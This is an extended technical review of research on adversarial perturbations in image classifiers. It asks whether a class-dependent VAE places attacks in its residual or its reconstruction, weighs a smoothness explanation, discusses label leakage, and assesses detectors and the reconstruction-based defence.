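The energy share of δ_G is ten times higher for the robust classifier, so the autoencoder does not lose every faint pattern. The robust classifier's perturbations are 17% longer, but that probably matters little. In Yuezhang and Wei's diffusion model, the compression rate for noise changed only from 0.230 to 0.239 as the limit rose from 2/255 to 16/255.

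Judging by the ℓ1 norms, the average change to a pixel value is roughly 92% of the allowed maximum for the robust classifier and 75% for the standard one. PGD reaches the maximum when it keeps pushing a value in the same direction, so the robust classifier's gradient probably changes sign less often during the attack.

Some of the attacks on the robust classifier also failed. It still classified four of the paper's eight example images correctly, whereas the standard classifier got all eight wrong. The averages in the table appear to include both successful and failed attacks. Separate averages would show whether the perturbations that fool the robust classifier also fall largely in the reconstruction.

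Yang and colleagues conclude that the robust classifier relies on both the residual and the reconstruction. They suggest that it is robust because an attack then has to alter both, which is harder. The norms are consistent with this explanation but don't directly show which information the classifier uses. A simpler possibility is that attacks on robust classifiers are smoother, and a blurry autoencoder reproduces smooth patterns better.

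### Smoothness as a rival explanation

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe fine detail. White noise has equal energy at every frequency on average, while natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that perturbations for a normally trained classifier are spread evenly across frequencies, and that adversarial training shifts them towards low frequencies. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports that PGD perturbations for an adversarially trained ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10 are also concentrated at low frequencies.

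A simple blur, which uses no information about classes, could therefore reproduce Yang and colleagues' result. Suppose that G keeps the lowest 4% of frequencies, about 41 of the 1,024 in each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, and erases the rest. The reconstruction would then contain 4% of a perturbation's energy if that energy were spread equally over all frequencies, and 40% if 40% of it were in the frequencies that G keeps.

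The aligned shares fit this explanation too. A gentler blur multiplies each frequency by a factor between 0 and 1. The energy share depends on the squares of these factors and the aligned share on the factors themselves, so the aligned share should be slightly higher. It is 5% against an energy share of 4% for the standard classifier, and 44% against 40% for the robust one. On restricted ImageNet, however, the aligned share is 4% and the energy share is 18%, which no blur of this kind could produce. The jumps of the VQ-VAE may matter more than smoothness there.

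The two explanations of the robust-classifier result are compatible. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that robust classifiers extract more information from low frequencies, and that attacks on them also shift that way. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* adds that such classifiers have smoother filters in their first layer and rely less on fine detail. Attacks on a robust classifier may therefore be smooth because the classifier relies on broad shapes.

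It is still unclear whether the CD-VAE's class term does anything beyond separating smooth patterns from fine ones. On CIFAR-10, the existing evidence favours smoothness as the simpler explanation. It rules out the possibility that the autoencoder discards every faint pattern, but not that it discards every fine one. But no study has yet measured both the frequencies and the CD-VAE split of the same perturbations, so smoothness may account for only part of the difference.

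Adversarial training also makes gradients more on-manifold. In Bordt and colleagues' digit experiment, it raised the on-manifold share of the gradient's energy to 46%. This is in the same range as the 40% in the CD-VAE's reconstruction, though the dataset and model differ. Smoothness and closeness to the manifold are hard to separate here because natural images vary most at low frequencies.

Frequency also affects whether the part of an attack in the reconstruction is harmful. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* reports that an ordinary classifier is vulnerable at almost every frequency, except perhaps the very lowest, and that removing high frequencies does not make it robust. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers still greatly reduced accuracy after filtering out either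 their high or their low frequencies. On Tiny ImageNet, most of the harm came from low frequencies. A blurry reconstruction could therefore contain little of an attack's energy but much of its harmful effect.

### Attacks that pass through an autoencoder

The results can reverse when an attack targets the autoencoder. In *Learning from Attacks*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to perturb images to raise the loss of a VAE. The VAE's reconstructions of the attacked images differed visibly from those of the clean images, mainly in colour. The perturbations were regular and grid-like, whereas those aimed at a classifier looked disorganised. Part of the grid pattern may come from the network that generated the perturbations, since attacks computed directly from gradients need not have the same texture.

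They also trained new classifiers on attacked CIFAR-10 images and tested them on clean ones. Accuracy was 81.70% after training on clean images, 82.94% with PGD attacks against the VAE, and 77.91% with PGD attacks against a classifier. Attacks on the VAE therefore left enough class information for a classifier to learn as well as from clean images. Since such attacks can strongly distort a reconstruction, a large δ_G doesn't imply that an attack has damaged the class signal.

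An attack that targets only the classifier can also change the reconstruction if the classifier and the autoencoder share an encoder. Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, trained such a model on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes. Its encoder produces a code of 100 numbers, from which a classifier predicts the class and a decoder rebuilds the image. When they used PGD to fool the classifier, the decoder's output in their examples also resembled the wrong class. For example, when an attacked 0 was classified as a 6, the decoder's output looked like a 6.

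In such a case, both parts of the perturbation can be much longer than the whole. If δ has length 1 and δ_G has length 5, δ_R has a length between 4 and 6, and most of it cancels the change to the reconstruction. A detector of large reconstruction errors would respond strongly, as Maggipinto and colleagues observed, but the large residual would not mean that the attack had left G's reconstruction unchanged.

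Comparing an attack with random noise may not show where the perturbation falls if the attack also changes which networks reconstruct the image. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) compares attacks with uniform random noise under the same ε. Its detector has a separate encoder and decoder for each class and uses the pair for the class that the classifier predicts. Random noise rarely changes the prediction, so the detector normally uses the right pair and the reconstruction error stays small. A successful attack does change the prediction, so the detector may, for example, reconstruct a cat with networks trained on dogs.

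This control is useful for checking that a detector doesn't flag harmless noise. Locating a perturbation, however, requires G to be the same function for both images. Kalaria and colleagues' detector would meet this condition if it used the true class for both the clean and the attacked image. The difference between attacks and noise would then come from the perturbations, not from a switch between networks.

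### Perturbations planted in training images

Perturbations added to training data to spoil it also test whether an autoencoder discards every small change. D-VAE, the purification method in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, combines the class-based decoder and the two training stages described earlier. The bottleneck is very tight in the first stage and looser in the second.

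The researchers also ran the second stage alone. They then trained a classifier on the purified CIFAR-10 images and measured its accuracy on clean test images:

| Planted perturbation | No purification | Second stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth colour blocks, the same for each class | 13% | 67% | 91% |
| One altered pixel, the same for each class | 22% | 52% | 89% |
| Targeted adversarial examples | 25% | 91% | 90% |

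The looser bottleneck evidently lets through enough of the two class-wide patterns to spoil training, but much less of the harmful content of the adversarial examples. The colour blocks fit the smoothness explanation, because a blurry reconstruction retains broad areas of colour. But a blur would remove most of a single bright pixel, which has energy at all frequencies, so smoothness doesn't explain why the altered pixel gets through.

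The exception may arise because the perturbation alters the same pixel in thousands of images. D-VAE trains on these perturbed images and can learn to reproduce that pixel, whereas the CD-VAE trains only on clean images and cannot learn this. These accuracies also measure the perturbation's effect on classification rather than its energy, and a faint trace of a repeated pixel may be enough to mislead a classifier.

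The class-based decoder's output looked like the colour blocks and altered pixels. The recovered colour blocks spoiled the training again when the researchers added them to clean training images, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell to about 15%. The decoder captured what made the colour-block pattern effective but did not match its pixels closely. The published squared error adds up to about 1.08 per image, slightly more than the pattern's own energy of 0.98.

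It couldn't separate the adversarial examples in the same way. They are the closest of these perturbations to attacks on a finished classifier, and their patterns vary more from image to image. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that attacks mostly fall outside the reconstruction, although they didn't measure δ_G.

How much detail a method loses doesn't fully determine which perturbations it removes. At a PSNR of about 28 decibels, training on JPEG-compressed adversarial examples gave 57% accuracy, compared with 90% for D-VAE. A plain VAE, without the class-based decoder, also did better than JPEG at similar image quality for the perturbations the researchers compared. VAEs removed two of three kinds of perturbation better than ordinary autoencoders with similar PSNRs, and the third about equally well. So two autoencoders with equally large residuals can treat the same perturbation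 differently, even if neither uses class labels.

### A protocol for the controls

A proper test would pass attacks and control perturbations through the same autoencoder and compare their compression rates. Each control preserves some properties of the attack and removes others:

| Control perturbation | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise scaled to the length of δ | ℓ2 length | Everything else about the pattern |
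| δ with its pixels shuffled | All the values, and so every norm | The spatial arrangement |
| Frequency-matched noise | ℓ2 length and the energy at each frequency | The positions of edges and details |
| δ from another image | The whole pattern | Its fit to the image |

Random noise with the same ε as an adversarial perturbation can have a different length. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value has an average ℓ2 length of 1.0, while Yang and colleagues' perturbations have a length of about 1.4 in the same units. The noise therefore has to be about 40% stronger to match them. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels avoids this problem, but the three colour values of each pixel have to stay together to preserve the relation between the colours.

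Experimenters can make frequency-matched noise by taking the Fourier transform of each colour channel of δ, which gives the strength and phase of every wave pattern, and then randomly shifting the phases. Using the same shifts in all three channels scrambles the positions of the details but preserves the relation between the colours. The shifts for opposite frequencies must be equal and opposite so that the inverse transform gives real-valued pixels. The noise has the same ℓ2 length and frequency content as the attack, although its largest change to a single pixel value may differ.

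All versions should go through the same steps, including any clipping to valid pixel values. Using several noise samples per image takes little compute and makes the baseline more precise. An experimenter should report the same lengths for every control as for the attack.

Suppose the attack has a compression rate of 0.20, as on CIFAR-10. If ordinary noise also has a rate of 0.20, blur is enough to explain the small δ_G. If ordinary noise has a rate of 0.40 but frequency-matched noise has 0.20, the attack's frequencies explain it. If both kinds of noise have a rate of 0.40, the cause must be some other feature of the pattern. Testing a perturbation taken from another image would then show whether that feature depends on the attacked image.

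The next step is to attack a second classifier, preferably a robust one, and repeat all the controls. If frequency-matched noise for the robust classifier also has a rate of about 0.63, smoothness explains the difference from the standard classifier. If the noise has a much lower rate, the robust attack contains something besides smoothness that G reproduces well.

Restricting the attack to a frequency band gives a more direct test. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) did this for adversarial training, first with four equal bands and then with 64 individual frequencies. An experimenter could similarly attack a standard and a robust classifier using only low frequencies, then only high ones. If the compression rate depends on the band but hardly on the classifier, the difference between the classifiers comes mainly from smoothness.

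The comparison proposed earlier, between a CD-VAE and an autoencoder with no class term (γ = 0) and the same residual energy, also needs the noise controls, because models with equal residual energy can still split noise differently. The ratio to compare is the attack's compression rate divided by that of frequency-matched noise. If it is 0.5 for the CD-VAE and 1 for the autoencoder, the class term has helped keep the attack out of the reconstruction. If the two ratios are equal, the class term has made no measurable difference beyond its effect on blur.

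## Testing which part carries the class signal

Yang and colleagues used clean images to test whether the residual contains what a classifier uses to recognise the object. Noise controls could not establish this, even if they showed that attacks favour the residual. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues trained one classifier on whole images, one on residuals and one on reconstructions, and tested each on all three kinds of image. They report γ = 2 for the CD-VAE that split the images.

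### The cross-training results

The table shows the percentage of test images that each classifier identified correctly. The last three columns also count an answer as correct if the true class was among the classifier's five most probable classes.

| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on x | Tested on R(x) | Tested on G(x) | Top five, x | Top five, R(x) | Top five, G(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
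| CIFAR-10 | x | 96.01 | 92.68 | 18.86 | 99.84 | 99.65 | 67.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | R(x) | 95.81 | 96.20 | 18.12 | 99.81 | 99.82 | 66.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | G(x) | 51.84 | 25.67 | 75.25 | 86.52 | 68.98 | 97.39 |
| Restricted ImageNet | x | 82.53 | 11.17 | 65.26 | 96.88 | 25.61 | 88.94 |
| Restricted ImageNet | R(x) | 63.33 | 82.14 | 5.36 | 82.14 | 96.47 | 12.01 |
| Restricted ImageNet | G(x) | 44.46 | 1.71 | 74.08 | 69.13 | 5.02 | 93.37 |

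Random guessing would give a top-one accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% on restricted ImageNet, which has 203 classes. Its top-five accuracy would be 50% and about 2.5%, respectively.

On CIFAR-10, the whole-image classifier correctly classifies 92.68% of the residuals R(x) but only 18.86% of the reconstructions G(x). Yang and colleagues conclude that the classifier ignores the class information in G(x), and that attacks on it therefore mainly distort the information that the image x and R(x) share.

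The pattern is reversed on ImageNet, where the whole-image classifier identifies 11.17% of residuals, R(x), and 65.26% of reconstructions, G(x). The paper mentions "only one exception" to the good transfer between x and R(x), but it gives no exception to its claim that the classifier trained on x performs poorly on G(x).

The part that carries the class signal differs between the two datasets, but the perturbation falls mainly in the residual on both. Measured by the aligned share, about 95% of it is missing from the reconstruction on each dataset. If attacks fell in the residual because the classifier finds the class there, the ImageNet attacks should have fallen mainly in the reconstruction. The explanation based on blur predicts the same location on both datasets.

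One possible reply is that a residual is unlike anything the whole-image classifier saw in training. It has little of the original colour and shading, and on ImageNet it is only 30% as long as the image. A classifier might use a dog's nose in a face and still fail to recognise the nose alone. Residuals do contain class information, since the classifier trained on ImageNet residuals identifies 82.14% of them, close to the ordinary classifier's accuracy on whole images.

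But a blurry reconstruction is also unlike a normal photograph, so the same reply weakens the CIFAR-10 result. The 18.86% may be due to unfamiliar input rather than the classifier ignoring the reconstruction. Anyone making this reply also has to explain why the whole-image classifier handles CIFAR-10 residuals so well when they are only 24% as long as the images.

Mixing parts from different images would be a fairer test. An experimenter could add the residual from a parrot image to the reconstruction of a dog image and see which animal the classifier predicts. The mixture would have both broad colours and fine detail, although its edges would not line up. Mixing images of two different dogs in the same way would show how much the mismatch alone harms classification.

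### Reconstructions still show the class

A classifier trained on reconstructions identifies 75.25% of them on CIFAR-10 and 74.08% on ImageNet, so G(x) is far from class-free. We can turn these accuracies into a minimum amount of information. If K classes are equally common and a classifier is wrong on a fraction e of images, Fano's inequality states that

I(input; y) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e · log₂(K − 1),

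where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The table applies this to the classifiers trained and tested on the same part.

| | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to name the class | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Minimum in G(x) | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Minimum in R(x) | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Minimum present in both | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The last row follows because the two minimums add up to more information than the class label contains. *FedFed* requires a valid split's reconstruction to contain no information about the label, and these splits are far from meeting that requirement.

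"Class-dependent" therefore means useful to a particular classifier at a particular γ, not that the residual holds all the class information. At the much lower γ used in the grey-box defence, Yang and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 86.81% of clean CIFAR-10 reconstructions.

### How a label can leak into the residual

Judging from the training gradients, high accuracy on residuals may partly reflect class information that G added, which need not correspond to anything in the photograph. G's encoder receives the whole image and could infer the class from it. G could then subtract a faint pattern p, specific to that class, from its reconstruction, and the pattern would appear in the residual. D would only have to learn ten such patterns to classify CIFAR-10.

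Such a code would change the residual very little. Suppose p is a fine checkerboard that changes every value by 0.04 on the scale of the published norms, about 1% of the brightness range. Its length is 0.04 × √3,072, or about 2.2, so it adds only 3% to the squared length of a typical CIFAR-10 residual. If the rest of the residual were spread evenly over all directions, its component along p would typically be about 0.23, so the pattern would stand out by nearly ten standard deviations.

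Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this kind of leakage in methods that explain a classification by picking out the important pixels. A selector network chooses the pixels, and a predictor network predicts the class from those pixels alone. Because the two networks train together, the selector can itself classify the image and encode the class in the positions of the pixels it chooses. One such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits with a single pixel per image.

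To detect whether the positions of the selected pixels encoded the class, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections of pixels, whose positions reveal nothing about the class. EVAL-X identified only 11.4% of the digits from the pixels L2X selected, which is close to guessing. For two other jointly trained methods, accuracy dropped from about 93% with their own predictors to 50.3% and 56.9% with EVAL-X. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections, and its accuracy dropped only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

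In a CD-VAE, G corresponds to the selector and D to the predictor. G has more freedom than a selector because it can adjust every pixel in the residual instead of only hiding some. But training may push G less strongly to add a class signal, because the reconstruction error penalises whatever it adds and the natural detail in the residual may already identify the class well enough.

Training a new classifier on the residuals can't reveal whether they contain a code for the class, because the new classifier can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR, a test that retrains a classifier on masked images. Using an existing classifier avoids that problem, but masked images differ from those it was trained on. The cross-training table combines both approaches, so its cells have different weaknesses.

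Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition. Let v be a selection of inputs, a the values of those inputs, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 if the method chooses v. An explanation encodes the label if, with positive probability, it produces a v and a for which

y and E_v are dependent, given x_v = a.

Put simply, the fact that the method chose these inputs helps to predict the class, over and above what the inputs themselves show.

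Encoding can use natural image content as well as meaningless pixels. In one of their experiments, each image contains two animal pictures and a patch of colour that determines which picture supplies the label. An explanation that shows the right animal but hides the colour is encoding, because the colour determines which animal it shows. G could similarly use the class to decide which natural details to leave out of the reconstruction. If it rebuilt grass accurately except behind horses, grass in the residual would indicate a horse, and nothing in the residual would look artificial.

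This kind of leakage is hard to detect. In the animal experiment, ROAR gave two encoding explanations the same score as the best honest one. EVAL-X scored both at −0.41, below the best explanation but above another honest one at −0.61. To address this, Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the dependence between y and E_v. It ranked every encoding explanation below both honest ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also reports that explanations built to encode the label can pass the EVAL-X check. On the Movies dataset, explanations of ten tokens (words or parts of words) reached 83.7%, above the cutoff for detecting encoding.

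These scores don't transfer directly to a CD-VAE, because a residual has no mask. The closest equivalent of EVAL-X would be a classifier trained on residuals from several autoencoders that have no class term and blur images by different amounts. This classifier could not have learned a code that only the CD-VAE uses, so a large drop in its accuracy on the CD-VAE's residuals would suggest leakage. As with EVAL-X, high accuracy would not rule out leakage completely.

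### Which results count against leakage

The residual classifiers' accuracy on whole images is the best evidence that they haven't just learned an arbitrary code that G adds to the residual. G subtracts from the reconstruction whatever it adds to the residual, so such a code would cancel out in the whole image x, and a classifier that had learned only the code would perform at chance. On CIFAR-10, the residual classifier is 95.81% accurate on whole images and 96.20% accurate on residuals, so it must have learned natural features.

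On ImageNet, the residual classifier's accuracy on whole images is 63.33%, which is also far above guessing but 19 percentage points below its accuracy on residuals. A code could account for some of that gap, as could the difference between whole images and the residuals the classifier was trained on.

The whole-image classifier's 92.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 residuals is also evidence against an arbitrary code, because this classifier had no chance to learn one. But G could still be adding patterns that point towards the true class, as its training encourages. Such patterns can transfer between networks, especially here, where D and the whole-image classifier have the same architecture. On ImageNet residuals, the whole-image classifier reaches only 11.17%, which isn't evidence against a code, while the residual classifier reaches 82.14%. This gap is much like L2X's between 11.4% and 96.0%,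 although unfamiliar input could also produce it.

Any pattern that G puts in the residual by subtracting it from the reconstruction also appears in the reconstruction with the opposite sign, where the blurry background should make it easier to detect. If a simple code were enough to classify 96% of CIFAR-10 residuals correctly, a classifier trained on reconstructions should do about as well, but it reaches only 75.25%. On ImageNet the two accuracies are much closer, at 74.08% and 82.14%, so the comparison is weaker evidence against a simple code there.

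The residual classifiers would be highly accurate on residuals with or without a code, so their accuracy doesn't show whether one exists. The low transfer accuracies between R(x) and G(x) are also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the two classifiers use different information, but a code with its sign reversed would also transfer badly, as would natural features that look different in a blurry image and in a residual.

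### Applying each part of the perturbation alone

All these results concern clean images, so they can't show which part of an attack changes the classifier's prediction. A direct test is to pass x + δ_R and x + δ_G separately to the attacked classifier, which Yang and colleagues do not report doing. This test needs no retraining, and neither input is a bare residual or a blurry reconstruction.

| Answer for x + δ_R | Answer for x + δ_G | Interpretation |
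|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The change to the residual is enough to fool the classifier, as Yang and colleagues' account predicts |
| Right | Wrong | The change to the reconstruction does the damage, even if it has little of the energy |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either change is enough |
| Right | Right | The two changes fool the classifier only in combination |

The experimenter should also record the scores, because PGD often pushes an image well past the point where the answer changes. Suppose the full attack raises the wrong class's score by 20 relative to the true class, while δ_R alone raises it by 14 and δ_G alone by 2. The remaining 4 comes from the interaction between δ_R and δ_G. Adding δ_G after δ_R would raise the score by 6 instead of 2, so the average effect of δ_G over the two orders of adding them is 4. The average for δ_R is 16, and the two averages add up to 20.

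On CIFAR-10, a wrong answer for x + δ_R would be weak evidence, because δ_R is almost identical to δ and x + δ_R is therefore almost identical to the attacked image. The result for x + δ_G is more informative, because δ_G should produce only about 5% of the effect if the classifier is nearly linear.

To separate the effect of a perturbation's content from that of its size, the experimenter could scale δ_G up to the length of δ_R and test it again. If the scaled δ_G fooled the classifier as often as δ_R, then δ_R's greater effect would come from its length and not from the class information in the residual. Testing random noise of the same length would show whether any perturbation of that size is enough to fool the classifier.

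The closest published result comes from the grey-box defence, where a classifier labels the reconstruction G(x′) = G(x) + δ_G. Comparing its accuracy on clean and attacked reconstructions therefore shows the effect of δ_G, but on G(x) instead of x. A PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 reduced this accuracy from 86.81% to 77.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.26% to 52.48% on ImageNet. The same attack reduced accuracy on whole images to zero, so δ_G did far less harm to G(x) than the whole perturbation did to x. There is no matching figure for δ_R.

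The whole-image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet reconstructions in the cross-training table is also 65.26%, but the paper gives γ = 0.2 for the defence and γ = 2 for cross-training. An exact match on 10,150 test images suggests that both figures come from the same model, in which case one of the γ values is wrong. If the true value is 0.2, the lower γ may help explain why ImageNet reconstructions are so recognisable.

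### Contrary claims about where attacks fall

Yang, Guo and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations* (AAAI 2021). They attribute a classifier's errors to changes in the class-irrelevant part of its internal representation, and say that the class-specific part should ideally stay the same.

The DRRDN network splits an encoder's output into two codes. The first is trained to predict the class of both clean and attacked images, with a further loss that penalizes information about whether the image was attacked. The second, called "class-irrelevant", is trained to predict whether the image was attacked, with a penalty on class information. Finding traces of the attack in the second code therefore shows that the training worked, but not that attacks naturally avoid class features.

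They also ran a latent-space version of the missing test. They combined codes from clean and attacked handwritten digits, reconstructed the full internal representation, and passed it to a standard classifier fine-tuned on such combinations.

| Class-specific code | Class-irrelevant code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 99.31% |
| Attacked | Clean | 99.02% |
| Clean | Attacked | 95.82% |
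| Attacked | Attacked | 95.01% |

The class-irrelevant code accounts for about 87% of the lost accuracy, averaged over the two orders. But the total loss is only 4.3 percentage points, and the attacks targeted DRRDN's own class-specific branch, which adversarial training had made robust. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary classifiers like the one targeted in the CD-VAE attacks.

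The two papers may well be describing the same features under different names. For example, a fine fur texture can help to identify a dog but be easy for an attacker to alter. A CD-VAE trains only on clean images, so D can use the texture, and it counts as class-dependent. In DRRDN, the class-specific code must stay the same before and after an attack, so training tends to remove the texture from it. Both defences discard the part where they locate the attack.

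Methods that split codes also disagree, so the difference between pixels and codes does not fully explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues use the attacked classifier's scores as the class part, so they place the attack there, whereas Yang, Guo and colleagues place it in the class-irrelevant code. *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* avoids the conflict by naming its parts for how they respond to attacks rather than how they relate to the class. What each part is trained to do seems to matter more than whether the method splits pixels or codes.

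DRRDN reconstructs an internal representation instead of an image, so its codes have no δ_G or δ_R to compare. An experimenter could still pass x + δ_G and x + δ_R through its encoder and measure how far each code moves. If δ_R mainly moved the class-irrelevant code, the two papers would be describing the same part of the attack.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that autoencoders generalise too well, so they reconstruct slightly perturbed images with little error. This claim seems to conflict with a small δ_G. They tried to detect attacks on CIFAR-10 from the length of an ordinary autoencoder's residual. For PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1, the probability that a random attacked image had a longer residual than a random clean one was 0.505, about chance. It rose to 0.778 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15, which allows perturbations up to eight times as long.

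However, a perturbation can fall in the residual and barely change its length. With CD-VAE on ImageNet, the average residual length grew only from 127.95 to 131.20, while the standard deviation between images was about 36. If the lengths are normally distributed, the chance that a random adversarial image has a longer residual than a random clean one would be about 0.53.

The same may be true of Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder. It compresses each image into 64 numbers, and a linear autoencoder with a code of that length would retain only about 2% of the energy of random noise. Their reconstruction errors can't confirm this, because each one measures the difference between an image and its own reconstruction. Comparing the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images would show directly how much of the perturbation the autoencoder reproduces.

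## Detecting and resisting attacks with the two parts

If attacks fall mainly in the residual, a detector should catch more of them when it examines R(x) instead of the whole image, and a classifier that reads only the reconstruction G(x′) should often still recognise the object. Yang and colleagues found that both predictions held when the attacker knew nothing about the autoencoder, but an attacker who knew the defence did far more damage.

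### Detection on the residual

Yang and colleagues took three existing detectors and fed them R(x) in place of x. All three start from an image's features, the numbers that an intermediate layer of a classifier computes for it, and compare them with the features of clean training images:

- Kernel density measures how crowded the clean features are around the new image's features f(x). It averages exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²/σ²) over the training images xᵢ, where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Attacked images tend to land in sparse regions.
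- Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance quadruples the number of neighbours, which gives a dimension of 2. Attacked images tend to have a higher dimension than clean ones.
- The Mahalanobis distance, √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)), measures how far the features are from the clean mean μ. The covariance matrix Σ gives more weight to directions in which clean features vary little.

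The table shows the true negative rate in per cent, first on x and then on R(x). For these detectors, the term usually means the share of attacked images caught when the threshold accepts 95% of clean ones, so guessing would score 5%. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the sign of the gradient.

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 42.38 → 57.10 | 73.12 → 96.56 | 70.62 → 97.04 |
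| CIFAR-10 | Local dimensionality | 69.05 → 92.60 | 71.52 → 87.54 | 72.57 → 87.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 94.91 → 99.68 | 77.23 → 99.13 | 76.70 → 99.13 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Kernel density | 8.76 → 99.40 | 99.25 → 100.0 | 44.02 → 92.85 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Local dimensionality | 44.28 → 99.91 | 97.80 → 99.43 | 53.78 → 61.32 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 34.69 → 100.0 | 99.18 → 99.99 | 44.16 → 95.42 |

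Yang and colleagues made 30 such comparisons, including those for two further attacks, and the rate rose in every one. The largest gain was for kernel density against FGSM on ImageNet, from barely above guessing to 99.40%. The ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet were harder to catch, probably because they were much weaker. At ImageNet's image size, an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows perturbations only about a sixteenth as long as those allowed by an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

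However, the detectors on x and those on R(x) also used different features and different attacked images. For the detectors on x, an ordinary classifier supplied the features and was the target of the attacks. For the detectors on R(x), the features came from D, the classifier trained on residuals together with the autoencoder, and the attacks targeted D too. An attack on a classifier of residuals may well fall in the residual, regardless of where attacks on ordinary classifiers fall. A fairer test would give every detector the same attacked images, aimed at an ordinary classifier, and would also compute D's features on whole images.

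Blur could also explain part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, the PGD perturbation from the location experiment is 11% as long as the image but 43% as long as the residual. Subtracting a blurry copy of the image therefore makes the perturbation about four times as large relative to what remains, and an autoencoder with no class term would have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison with such an autoencoder or a test of whether their detectors also flag random noise.

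Detectors trained only on FGSM also did better on R(x) than on x against the other four attacks. But six of the eight results for local dimensionality are identical to those in the main experiment, so it is unclear how the two experiments differed.

### Detectors under informed attack

Detection became much harder when the attacker knew both the classifier and the detector. On CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ limit, the Mahalanobis detector's detection rate fell from 99.13% to 59.25% on residuals and from 77.23% to 27.64% on whole images. The advantage of using residuals was larger under an ℓ2 limit, where the detector caught 87.97% of attacks using residuals and 27.16% using whole images.

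Other detectors use the size of the residual instead of its features. Some methods for spotting AI-generated images rely on the assumption that an image generator's own autoencoder reconstructs generated images more accurately than real photographs, so a small error suggests a fake. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) tested three such detectors on 300 generated and 100 real images. Slight changes to the generated images raised their reconstruction error enough to make them pass as real. When the changes were limited to 3/255 to 4/255, the detectors generally did no better than chance. The altered images also evaded detectors that used a different autoencoder from the one under attack, and moderate blurring or JPEG compression did not reliably remove the effect.

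The result shows that an attacker can control reconstruction error with a very small change to the image. It doesn't directly predict how a CD-VAE detector would fail, because these attackers wanted a larger residual, while someone attacking an object classifier would want the residual to look normal.

### Classifying the reconstruction

To defend against attacks, Yang and colleagues discarded the residual and classified only the reconstruction, G(x′). Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.05% under the grey-box PGD attack described earlier, compared with zero for an ordinary classifier of whole images. Under three other attacks that add a perturbation to the pixel values, accuracy was between 77% and 78.3%.

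The price is lower accuracy on clean images, which fell from 96.01% to 86.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.53% to 65.26% on restricted ImageNet. The defence therefore pays off only if attacks are common enough. Let p be the share of images under attack. On CIFAR-10, the defence gains 77.05 percentage points on attacked images and loses 9.20 on clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy when

77.05p > 9.20(1 − p),

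that is, when p is above about 11%. On ImageNet, where accuracy under the same attack was 52.48%, the threshold is about 25%. This calculation counts all errors equally, which would be wrong wherever an attacker's errors do more harm than accidental ones.

The defence did badly against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of adding a pattern to them, with accuracy of 19.41% on CIFAR-10 and 4.75% on ImageNet. This is likely because a slightly warped image of a dog is still smooth and dog-like, so an autoencoder can reproduce it with the warp included. The finding that perturbations fall in the residual may therefore not extend to attacks that distort shapes. Yang and colleagues do not report δ_G and δ_R for StAdv, although these would be easy to measure.

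The CD-VAE trained only on clean images, while the denoiser HGD and the generative model APE-GAN learned to remove perturbations from attacked training images. The CD-VAE still beat both against the four pixel-value attacks. Its lead over HGD was small, at 77.05% to 75.93% against PGD with an ℓ∞ limit, and HGD did better against StAdv, with 23.04%.

The comparison with adversarial training is less fair. An adversarially trained classifier scored 51.7% under the same kind of PGD attack, compared with 77.05% in the CD-VAE test, but the attacker in the CD-VAE test did not know about the autoencoder. The 51.7% probably comes from a direct attack on the adversarially trained classifier, because that classifier scored a similar 49.0% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

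### The attack follows the classifier

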